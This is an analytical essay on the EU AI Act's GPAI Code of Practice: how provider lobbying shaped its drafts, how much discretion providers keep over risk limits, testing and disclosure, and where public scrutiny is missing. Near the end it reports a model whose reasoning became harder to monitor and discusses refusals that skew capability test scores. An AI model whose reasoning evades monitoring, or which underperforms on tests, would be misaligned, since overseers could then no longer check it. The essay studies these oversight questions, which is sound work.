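If we credit Google and Microsoft with the March change because the text matched their requests, we should also credit civil society and the lawmakers with the partial reversal in July. The reversal is also evidence against the idea that providers controlled the outcome, because it took away part of what they had gained in March.

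### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

Many providers train on datasets that somebody else collected. Under Measure 2.3 of the second draft, signatories would have carried out "a copyright due diligence" when they acquired one under an agreement. Suppose a provider buys a million scanned magazine pages from a data broker. It would have had to make reasonable efforts to:

1. ask the broker for assurances about the copyright status of the pages, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of copyright exceptions
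2. consider whether those assurances were plausible
3. examine random samples from the dataset if the assurances were not good enough.

It would not have had to check every page. The Chairs had written this limit into the measure, along with a lighter documentation duty for small companies.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked the Chairs to "remove Measures 2.3 and 2.4", arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof. Measure 2.4 covered lawful access to the works a provider mines for training. Rightsholders wanted much stricter rules. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that authors needed "full title-by-title transparency" about training data to file complaints or check whether providers respected their opt-outs.

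The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Asking a broker for information is much less work than judging whether the answers are plausible and taking samples. The Chair and Vice-Chair of the copyright section described the text as "simplified and clearer" in their introduction to the section, published by the European Commission. That description is true but omits that the text was also weaker.

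The final Copyright chapter has no separate measure on third-party datasets and no longer specifies any checks for them, though providers still need a general copyright policy, which should cover all their training data. The Code kept lawful access as a measure on web crawling. Microsoft had asked for two deletions and got one, in two steps. Rightsholders did not get the list of titles they had asked for.

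This is probably the clearest match with a provider's request among the six provisions, and it concerns copyright, where providers seem to have pushed hardest. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Providers did better on copyright than on evaluation, as we would expect if lobbying worked. But two subjects are a small sample, and the law on them differs. The Act requires a copyright *policy*, which gave the Chairs a good legal reason not to require proof about each dataset.

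One of the investigators' other copyright examples is weaker. They wrote that a prohibition on infringing uses of a model had become reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, but these were separate measures in the second draft. Signatories would prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, and would also make "best efforts" to prevent the model from reproducing works it was trained on. The final chapter keeps the prohibition, and the commitment on output changed from best efforts to reasonable efforts, which is a smaller change than the investigators described.

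### Testing by independent external evaluators

The Chairs explained the measure on outside assessment more fully than any other in the second draft. Some participants had wanted stricter requirements than the first draft contained, and others wanted the measure to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular worried that there were too few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that outside assessment could turn into approval before release.

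The Chairs chose a compromise. Under the European Commission's second draft, a signatory would bring in qualified outside assessors before release if it could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. If it could not find an assessor after a genuine search, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

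Signatories would also have given outside researchers "non-restrictive access" to their models after release. Microsoft objected that this went "far beyond" current practice, in which companies give a few selected assessors access under strict conditions. It suggested that the Code recognise alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. The joint paper from several providers had gone further, calling deeper access to a model's workings a red line.

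In the final text, the European Commission published these terms:

- External evaluators must test the model before release unless it is about as safe as an existing model, or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified.
- They must get adequate access, including "as appropriate" to internal data such as activations (the signals inside the model) and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
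- They should have enough time. For most risks, at least 20 business days is appropriate.
- After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, unless it is about as safe as an existing one.
- A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

Providers wanted evaluators not to publish, but the final text protects publication. Publication can normally be delayed by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is shorter than the 60-day notification period the Chairs had suggested in December.

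They did get some concessions. "Non-restrictive" access became "adequate" access, and they can choose evaluators using their own published criteria. After release, providers can give access through an API alone. The rule that a provider must seek help when it lacks expertise also disappeared, although most of the cases it covered would now fall under the general requirement.

In their letter on the third draft, the groups assembled by CDT complained that outside assessment "only applies to systemic risks that model providers have themselves identified". This is still largely true. If a provider decides that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk, it doesn't have to let anyone else test for it before release, so the wording of Appendix 1 also affects what evaluators examine.

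### Regular updates

The second draft contained several six-month deadlines. Signatories would reassess the risks of a model on the market at least every six months, and check at similar intervals whether their Framework was still adequate. Six months after releasing a model, they would check whether they had followed the Framework. Under one indicator, they would rerun all evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk every six months.

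Microsoft wanted signatories to update their Model Reports after major shifts in risk, not on fixed dates. The final text requires both. A signatory must update a Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. It must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

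It doesn't have to send that regular update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as an existing one. Assessments of the Framework are now due every 12 months, or sooner if something has gone wrong.

These exceptions address a complaint in the providers' joint paper that they would have to repeat evaluations even when nothing had changed. Under the second draft, a provider with five models above the compute threshold would have faced ten rounds of reassessment a year. It now has no six-monthly updates to make if none of the models changes, and about four a year if its two most capable models change all the time.

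The rule on reporting model changes looks like a compromise. It takes account of the providers' best argument, but they still can't fully decide for themselves when a change to their most capable models is big enough to report.

### Publication

The Chairs wrote in the second draft that they had revised the commitment on publication "following provider feedback" that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The revision let signatories remove commercially sensitive information if publishing it would bring little benefit to society. Signatories could also publish a model card (the shorter description that companies often release with a new model) instead of the report.

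Even so, the second draft committed signatories to "publishing their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents". Its suggested deadlines were 15 working days after the Framework went to the AI Office and five days after a model's release.

At the closing session, the organisers announced the removal of the provisions on public transparency, but the final text includes Measure 10.2, titled "Public transparency". Under this measure, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information, and need not publish anything about a model that is about as safe as an existing one.

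Either the presentation made the cut sound larger than it was, or the Chairs restored some of what had been cut in the last week, perhaps partly because of the protest letter sent the day after the session. Comparing the text behind the presentation with the published text would settle this, but the earlier text is not public.

Compared with the second draft, providers got most of what they wanted. They no longer have a general commitment to publish, and they are the first to judge when publication is necessary. The legal argument for dropping the general commitment was quite strong, since the Act requires providers to publish only the training summary. But it was equally strong in December, when the Chairs had heard it and kept a general commitment anyway.

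### Key performance indicators

The second draft had more than 60 key performance indicators, which were meant to help judge whether a signatory had carried out a measure. Some simply asked for a document. Others set numerical targets:

- Larger providers would devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research.
- For the most serious risks, the engineering time spent on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests would be 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project.
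- Half of the companies licensing a model would report "actionable evidence" about the most serious risks.

Microsoft criticised the targets for engineering hours, which it thought would lock in current methods and discourage automation. It asked for indicators that were "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible". The Chairs went further and dropped all the indicators. In the third draft, published by the European Commission, they wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments" and that nobody should expect indicators in the final Code.

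The Chairs had good reasons of their own to remove many of the indicators, though not necessarily all of them, so Microsoft should not get all the credit. The indicators were unfinished, and the Chairs had called them preliminary. They had printed one indicator twice, under two different measures. The target for licensees was a bad one, because a provider whose customers found nothing to report would have missed it. The Chairs had also said they wanted to avoid measures that companies could satisfy on paper.

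Some of the precision remains in the reporting duties. Signatories must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This helps the AI Office check a test, but it doesn't specify how much effort a company should put into testing, which the final text mostly describes with words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

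### What a match can show

The best evidence of cause and effect is what the Chairs wrote when they made a change. In the second draft, they added short explanations to most of the safety commitments. Four of these identify providers as the source of a concern, and in each case the Chairs described how they had tried to meet it:

| Subject | Providers' concern | What the Chairs did |
| --- | --- | --- |
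| External assessment | It could become approval before release | Specified when it was needed, and made clear that providers could disagree with the findings |
| Estimates of computing power | There were no clear standards | Referred to standards only where they exist |
| Timing of Model Reports | Sending them early might imply a need for approval | Made them due at release, not before |
| Publication | Burdensome and beyond the Act | Allowed more redactions and substitutes |

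None of the explanations attributes a change to civil society, academics or rightsholders. Groups other than providers appear only as "stakeholders", "respondents" or "some respondents". These four cases show that providers' comments changed the text, even before the most public lobbying in early 2025. Other groups' comments may also have had an effect, since the Chairs may have found it natural to name providers when discussing the burden on them.

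For later changes the public explanations are thinner. The European Commission wrote that the improvements in the third draft were "based on the feedback received", but not whose feedback. A match between a request and the text could then have several other causes:

- The AI Office gave the Chairs legal advice and may have told them that a measure went beyond the Act.
- A Member State may have asked for the change. This could still be the result of lobbying, since Google and Microsoft also sent papers to governments.
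- The Chairs may have found a problem themselves, as they probably did with some of the indicators.
- Several groups may have asked for the same thing.

Counting successful requests can also mislead because some parties may ask for more than they want. If two companies want a softer copyright measure, one might ask for exactly that while the other asks for deletion, hoping to get a softer measure as a compromise. If the Chairs then soften the measure, the first company seems to have won completely and the second only partly, although both got what they wanted. Providers may therefore have lost less on evaluator access than their requests suggest. Rightsholders could have used the same tactic, so their demands may also exceed what they would have accepted.

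Comparing drafts also misses anything that happened before the first draft. Providers met the Chairs three weeks before it was published. If they persuaded the Chairs to leave something out, the drafts would show no change.

The table's result also depends on which provisions it includes. Adding security would have made the outcome look better for providers. Under the second draft, signatories would have protected unreleased model weights to the standard of a named outside benchmark. Microsoft wanted more flexibility, and in the final text signatories define their own security goal, within limits, and may replace the listed protections with equivalent ones. Adding near-misses would have made the outcome look worse for providers. Microsoft wanted providers to report only confirmed serious incidents, but under the final text signatories provide information on near-misses that can reasonably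 be connected to a serious incident.

The comparison supports the fairly modest claim that providers' comments caused some changes and that most of the others were in line with their requests. However, the Chairs refused requests that providers cared about a lot, and strengthened the section on fundamental rights after civil society and lawmakers objected. These findings fit neither the claim that the industry wrote the Code nor Google's complaint that other groups outweighed the companies.

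### The missing comments

A better test would start from the comments themselves, but no full set appears to be public. The survey responses on the drafts are confidential, so the test would have to rely on the 2024 consultation responses that Gorwa requested.

The EU's law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse a request in order to protect, for example, commercial interests. The Commission normally consults outsiders before deciding whether to release their documents, unless the answer is already clear. Gorwa argued that the answer was clear here because everyone who took part had accepted that their documents might be published, so the Commission would not need to contact the companies or black out any text. The Commission had also identified the 22 documents from providers already, so it would not have to search for them.

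The Commission's last two replies had five and 14 attachments, at least some of which were probably cover letters or explanations. Even if all 19 were providers' submissions, they would not be the full set of 22 unless some files contained more than one. Gorwa may have received part of what the request covered, but other researchers can't use it unless somebody publishes it.

Even all 22 documents would help only with the start of the process. They date from before the first draft, so they can't show what providers thought of the changes in the later ones. To trace influence on the final text, a researcher would need:

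- the survey responses on all three drafts, marked by type of participant
- the minutes of the provider workshops and of the Chairs' meetings with other groups
- the AI Office's legal advice and the comments from Member States
- the working versions between the third draft and the final text, when participants could no longer see what was changing.

The surveys would suit this well because participants could rate and comment on each measure separately. A researcher could take the measures on which most providers and most civil society groups wanted opposite things, and count how often the Chairs sided with each group. Measures on which everyone agreed couldn't be used to compare the groups' influence.

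Suppose there were 40 contested measures and the text moved towards the providers on 30. That would be much stronger evidence than six hand-picked provisions, but how to read it would depend heavily on the legal advice. If the AI Office had told the Chairs that the Act required 20 of those 30 changes, 20 contested measures would remain, and the text would have moved towards the providers on only half of them.

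## What the Code leaves to each provider, and who sees the result

Even a full set of comments on the drafts would only show who shaped the wording of the Code. In the Safety and Security chapter, a lot also depends on how each provider applies that wording. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to decide which risks to examine, how to test for them, how much risk to accept and whether to go ahead. The chapter fixes the order of these decisions and sets some minimum requirements, but leaves most of the judgement to the provider.

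### Choosing which risks to examine

Under Commitment 2, a signatory must examine the four risks on the mandatory list and decides for itself which others are systemic.

The chapter gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. Six more characteristics, such as harm that happens quickly or is hard to reverse, can help show that a risk is systemic, but no rule sets how many of the six a risk needs.

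For each risk it identifies, the provider then writes scenarios of how harm could happen. Their number and level of detail must be "appropriate". In later tests, the testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people who misuse it in the scenarios. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods in any case, but a scenario about a teenager sets a much lower minimum than one about a professional criminal group.

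### Testing for them

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The provider gathers general information, tests the model, works out how harm could unfold, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release.

The rules on testing are fairly demanding. Tests must be at least state-of-the-art and include some open-ended exploration to catch unexpected behaviour. The results must be accurate, reproducible and a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. As *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out, the results of lighter tests can also lead to more extensive ones. The provider chooses when to run the lighter tests but has to justify the timing in its Framework.

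Each provider also chooses its test methods and the format of its risk estimate. Suppose one provider reports a 2% to 4% chance of serious harm and another reports a "moderate" risk. Measure 3.4 allows both formats, but the AI Office couldn't tell from these estimates which model was more dangerous.

### Setting the limit

Under Measure 4.1, the provider decides how much risk is too much. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must set "risk tiers", levels of danger defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

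The provider must also add a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the test, that the test missed some of its abilities, or that users will get around the safeguards. The chapter sets no common tiers and no minimum margin, so the provider chooses the test, the score that counts as dangerous, and how far below that score the model has to stay.

CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought it critical that providers must set these limits in advance and so could not "adjust their level of tolerance flexibly" before a release. This requirement is a real improvement because, according to CSET, reviews of the leading companies had found that almost none had defined acceptable risk levels.

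But CSET overstates how firmly the Code ties a provider to its limit. A signatory can update its Framework, and no measure expressly forbids it to raise a limit after a disappointing test. The signatory would have to justify the new limit, record how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the updated Framework within five business days.

Competition can also affect the limit. Signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A provider with such a clause in its Framework may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The Safety and Security chapter doesn't mention these clauses. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate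 safeguards.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider tests how many hacking tasks its model can complete. It decides a model that completes 30% of them is too dangerous to release with its current safeguards. It adds a safety margin of five percentage points, so the effective limit is 25%.

The model completes 22% of the tasks. With a different set of similar tasks the score would have been a little higher or lower, so the provider calculates a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 18% to 26%. The result depends on which number it uses:

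- The score itself, 22%, is below 25%, so the provider can release the model.
- The top of the interval, 26%, is above 25%, so the provider has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

The Code has no rule on whether the score or the top of the interval counts. The provider could argue for the score because the margin is there to absorb uncertainty, and even 26% is well below the original limit of 30%. A critic could argue for the top of the interval because the interval covers only chance variation between tasks, while the margin also has to cover missed abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If chance variation uses up four of the five points, only one is left for everything else. The critic's argument seems stronger, but a provider could reasonably defend either rule.

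Whether the model passes also depends on the number of tasks in the test. An interval this wide corresponds to about 410 tasks. With 750 tasks and the same 22% score, the top of the interval would fall just below 25% and the model would pass under both rules. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of an accurate test but gives no number.

The Framework must describe how the provider will use its tiers, so a careful provider would choose between the two rules before it knew the score. If the Framework only requires the result to stay below the limit after the margin is applied, the staff will choose later, when they know which rule lets them release the model.

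### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. But the company that wants to release the model also decides what level of risk is acceptable, runs or commissions the tests, and applies the rule. External evaluators can't stop a release, though the provider must report whether and how their input informed the decision.

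Commitment 5 lets each provider choose its safeguards, as long as they are appropriate and hold up against people who try to defeat them. The chapter lists eight examples, none of them compulsory. The security rules in Commitment 6 are much more specific. At a minimum, a provider must protect against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. There is no similar figure for how much a model may help someone trying to build a weapon. Computer security is an older field with more settled practice, which probably made it easier to write down a minimum.

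Commitment 8 adds checks inside the company. For example, it suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. Even this commitment needs considerable interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, is entirely about what the commitment means and what providers should do first.

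### When a provider can skip steps

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, its provider can skip external evaluation, six-monthly updates and the published summary of the Model Report.

The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, and there must be no other known reasons to expect more risk. The older model must also qualify as safe. A model released before the Code came out can qualify even if it never had a Model Report, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

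Providers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. This makes sense for a single comparison, but small increases could add up over several. Suppose a provider treats model B as similarly safe to model A, although B scores slightly higher. Once B has gone through the assessment and the AI Office has its report, the provider can compare C with B, and later D with C. No rule requires it to compare D with A. The AI Office could notice the cumulative increase, because the provider must justify each comparison in a Model Report, but external evaluators might never test B, C or D before release.

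### Explaining the decision to the AI Office

The Model Report has five main parts:

- a description of the model and how it should behave (Measure 7.1)
- the reasons for proceeding, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold (7.2)
- the results of the risk assessment, with an explanation of how the provider ran and scored its tests (7.3)
- any reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none (7.4)
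- developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much cheaper way to train capable models (7.5).

In the worked example, the AI Office would receive the 22% score and the description of the test. No measure mentions confidence intervals, but the AI Office could calculate one from the number of tasks or ask the provider for it.

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. For signatories this is too strong, since they must explain the decision to proceed and keep records of other key decisions. But the provider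 decides which decisions are "key", and the AI Office sees those records only if it asks. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible while leaving providers free to make them.

### How much freedom this leaves in practice

The best recent evidence on this comes from biology. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, concludes that existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found that this makes oversight harder in three ways:

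- Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are difficult to compare.
- Evaluations mostly cover the standard public version of a model. They pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those in "trusted access" programmes for selected users.
- Outsiders have little insight into how providers monitor new findings about biological risk and respond to them, before or after release.

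Two companies could each report that their model "adds little" but mean different things, because they used different baselines. One might compare people using its model with people using a search engine, while the other compares its model's answers with those of trained biologists.

The Code requires measurable tiers for the risks on its mandatory list, including biological risk. Providers can use other criteria for risks outside the list, such as discrimination, so they probably have at least as much freedom with those risks as with biological risk.

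GovAI makes nine recommendations. One priority is for providers to link each capability threshold to a named response. At present, a Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. Another priority is a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. Some recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

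GovAI also has a stake in the subject. The AI Office hired a group of organisations, including GovAI and SecureBio, to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI (SecureBio, 2026), and more detailed requirements could mean more work for such groups. SecureBio's task is to develop biological threat evaluations. If the AI Office ran the same tests on every provider's model, it could compare the models without relying on each company's methods.

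### What counts as "appropriate" access

External evaluators depend on the provider for model access, information and time. Appendix 3 requires the provider to give them what is adequate or appropriate for the risk. The glossary allows an appropriate method to be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, so providers' own practices help set the standard.

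Many of those habits were already close to the draft Code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in the third draft with companies' own documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. But a passage in a policy document doesn't prove that the company follows it, and CSET thought the final chapter went well beyond what companies were actually doing.

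Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to work out what "appropriate" access could mean in practice. They proposed three levels and matched each to one of the standards in the glossary:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Matching standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs, including from versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, topics left out of the training data | Best practice |
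| 2 | Grey-box: also train the model further on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Detailed description of the provider's own tests | State of the art |
| 3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal signals | Full internal test reports and transcripts | More innovative |

The differences matter because a model can have dangerous abilities that don't show up in its ordinary answers. An evaluator with black-box access may try many prompts and still miss abilities that further training could bring out. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could reduce the security risk of deeper access, for example by keeping the model on their own servers. They considered level 2 "clearly within reach".

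Their mapping is one reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could disagree. They also relied on public information, so they may have missed some of the access that companies gave evaluators. Elsewhere in the chapter, the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". On that reading, level 1 would often not be enough.

The time given to external evaluators is easier to check, because the Code suggests at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had only about one week, roughly a quarter of that time, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 came out before the Code, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after Anthropic had signed it. This suggests that a figure in the Code may not change practice immediately, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and a similarly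 safe model needs no external evaluation.

### Who sees what, and when

Access to the results varies a lot between the AI Office and everyone else:

| Who | What they can see | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Full Framework | Within five business days of its confirmation, so about a week before release at the latest |
| AI Office | Full Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
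| External evaluators before release | The model and related information, as appropriate | Usually for at least 20 business days, unless an exemption applies |
| External evaluators after release | The most capable version, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards | After release, if the provider selects them |
| Downstream companies | Technical documentation under Article 53 | When they plan to build on the model |
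| Public | Summary of training content, and summaries of the Framework and Model Report "as necessary" | No deadline in the Code for the safety summaries |

The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk. The test results, the samples of the model's answers and the external evaluators' reports can follow later. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office might therefore have the provider's reasons for considering the model safe but not the evidence to check them.

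Evaluators who test a model after release have clearer rights to publish than those who test it before. The protection from retaliation and the 30-business-day limit on delaying findings appear only in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release. For evaluators who test earlier, Measure 7.4 refers to their "control over the publication of their findings", subject to existing confidentiality obligations. How soon they can publish therefore depends largely on their contract with the provider.

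The Code gives downstream companies no right to either safety document, although a provider can agree to share information with them. They mainly receive a technical description. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, based 21 questions about providers' openness on the Code's Transparency chapter and its documentation form. The questions cover areas such as architecture, training data, energy use and whether the provider has signed the Code, but not the provider's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. A hospital or public authority would have to ask for those reasons separately.

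The AI Office can't freely share what it receives. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the chapter's introductory principles that the AI Office will treat such information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the authorities to protect confidential business information, including trade secrets. A member of the public could still request a Model Report under the EU's law on access to documents, but the law's exception for commercial interests could apply.

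The public has to rely mostly on the summaries that signatories publish, when necessary, under Measure 10.2. A summary of a Model Report must at least give a general description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. In the worked example, the provider could write that the model "remained below the limit for hacking ability" without giving the score, the margin or the interval. Readers then could not tell that the result depended on which number the provider used.

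### No time for public comment before release

Suppose a provider releases a new model on Monday, 1 March 2027, and uses all the time the Code allows. Ignoring public holidays, the dates would look like this:

- **1 February:** external evaluators start work, if they get 20 business days.
- **15 February:** last day for the provider to confirm its Framework.
- **22 February:** last day to give the Framework to the AI Office.
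- **1 March:** the model goes on the market, and the AI Office has the Model Report or an interim version.
- **22 March:** last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts the delay.

There is no deadline for telling the public anything about the model's safety. Under the rules on monitoring after release, if an evaluator reports a problem to the provider on 15 March, the provider can normally delay publication until 26 April, eight weeks after people started using the model.

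The Code mentions outside input at several points but never requires providers to consult the public. A provider must describe in its Framework "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders influences its decisions, but one that consults nobody only has to say so. The Code also suggests eight ways to gather information about a risk, including community consultations and interviews with ordinary people, and eleven methods of monitoring after release, including talks with affected people.

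Even if a provider consulted people before release, it could ask them about a model's possible effects without showing them its test results or its reasons for going ahead. Article 78 doesn't prevent a provider from publishing its own Model Report early and inviting comments, but no measure in the Code requires it to.

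## Whether a say on the rules can replace scrutiny of individual models

The lack of public comment on individual models may be a gap, or it may be a sensible division of labour in which the public helps write the rules and experts apply them.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents on involving people in AI development and found five expected benefits, including shifting some decision power and enabling public scrutiny. Participants in drafting the Code gained a little decision power, but people disagree about whether that reduces the need for public scrutiny.

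### The argument that it can

Nobody in the dispute over the Code seems to have made this argument in full. This version is a reconstruction from the way the Code works and from points that providers and commentators have made separately:

1. The public's contribution is to questions of value, such as which harms matter most. These questions are the same for every model, so people can settle them once, in the rules.
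2. Applying the rules to a model is technical work, and the AI Office has experts who can do it.
3. Model Reports contain commercial secrets and information that could help attackers.
4. Providers release models too quickly for a public comment period.

If all four are true, the public loses little when only the AI Office reads the reports.

Some people hold parts of this view. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, described the Code as turning the Act's general requirements into "concrete standards", which is roughly a premise of the argument. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, providers have resisted broad disclosure and often prefer to assess themselves. But they objected to disclosure over its costs and risks, and did not argue that public consultation had made it unnecessary.

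### The argument that it cannot

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. The Code prescribes a process and leaves the limits to providers, so judgements of value return with every model.
2. A provider can misapply a good rule, and nobody can see the mistake by reading the rule.
3. Nobody can tell whether the rules work without seeing the results.

On this view, people who commented on the Code still need some way to examine the models. Martino Lena has argued for the premise about values. In July 2025, the Chairs removed the public transparency provisions, and some groups protested. Those groups probably accepted the conclusion, since several had taken part in the drafting and still wanted providers to publish. The complete argument is again a reconstruction.

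### How exact a rule has to be

One test is to give the same evidence to two competent teams that both follow the rule in good faith. If they have to reach the same decision, the people who shaped the rule have in effect settled the case. If one team could release the model and the other hold it back, the rule leaves part of the decision open.

In aviation, a rule comes close to replacing judgement of individual cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. The regulator sets the limit, not the manufacturer. British nuclear rules replace such judgement only at the extremes. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits is a hundredfold range where somebody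 has to judge the particular plant.

The Code fails the test because two careful providers could make opposite decisions about a model with the same score. A template Framework by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets developers customise its sample wording for unacceptable levels of risk. Ziosi, who was one of the Code's Vice-Chairs, and colleagues found that some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others strengthen their safeguards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still recommended that OpenAI, a signatory, make its thresholds measurable and "externally enforceable".

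The Code also leaves open some questions that it could have settled for everyone. For example, it requires a model's overall risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify whether a lower risk of cyberattacks can make up for a higher risk of biological weapons. People could have debated this general question of value during the drafting.

They could also debate the limits themselves. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), US safety thresholds for critical systems have largely come from democratic deliberation involving elected representatives, regulators and experts, while AI developers now seek to set their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from academia, industry, civil society and government. Such discussions don't require access to any company's secrets and don't have to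 take place between the end of a model's training and its release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) noted that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". At present, those people mostly work for providers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google DeepMind had asked the public what levels of risk were acceptable, and gave the company 10% on that criterion.

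Measurement is a harder problem. Suppose the public decided that the yearly chance of a model helping to cause a mass-casualty attack must stay below one in a million. Nobody can reliably turn that into a maximum score on a biology test. Companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that this often neglects outside factors such as the threat landscape. So even if the public agreed on a limit, it would have to rely on each provider to translate that limit into test scores.

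An exact limit wouldn't prevent mistakes either. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so a manufacturer can't show by test flights alone that its aircraft meets the limit. It has to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how they fail together, and nobody could detect an error in that calculation by reading the rule. Similarly, in AI, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit the safety margins that regulatory documents require, which nobody could have learned from the requirement alone.

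### Choices that look technical

Outsiders can't contest a provider's value judgment unless they know the provider made one. In November 2026, Martino Lena therefore wanted providers to disclose these judgments and identify them as choices, even when they look like questions of method.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (a public report on the model) gives one example. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it may also refuse during capability tests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, as if the model could have completed the task.

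Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and about 29% if the company leaves them out. Only the first method, OpenAI's, would put the model over a 40% limit. It is the most cautious of the three, and Martino Lena calls it defensible. But choosing it means deciding that missing a danger is worse than overstating one, and the card did not distinguish this judgment from a technical decision.

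OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, with the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science could make it possible to measure the loss more precisely, but not to determine how much to accept. In Martino Lena's remaining example, Anthropic itself decided what access outsiders would get. It did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later it committed itself to embedded outside evaluators.

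Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include a public taxonomy of the steps at which developers have to make choices like these. The taxonomy would belong to the AI Office and could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The AI Office could then see where most companies agree and which ones regularly differ.

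This addresses the problem of hidden values well but helps much less with mistakes, because a company can disclose that it counts refusals as successes and then count them wrongly. Companies could also give the same vague principle for every decision. Both the taxonomy and the providers' entries would have to be public for anyone other than the AI Office to contest the choices.

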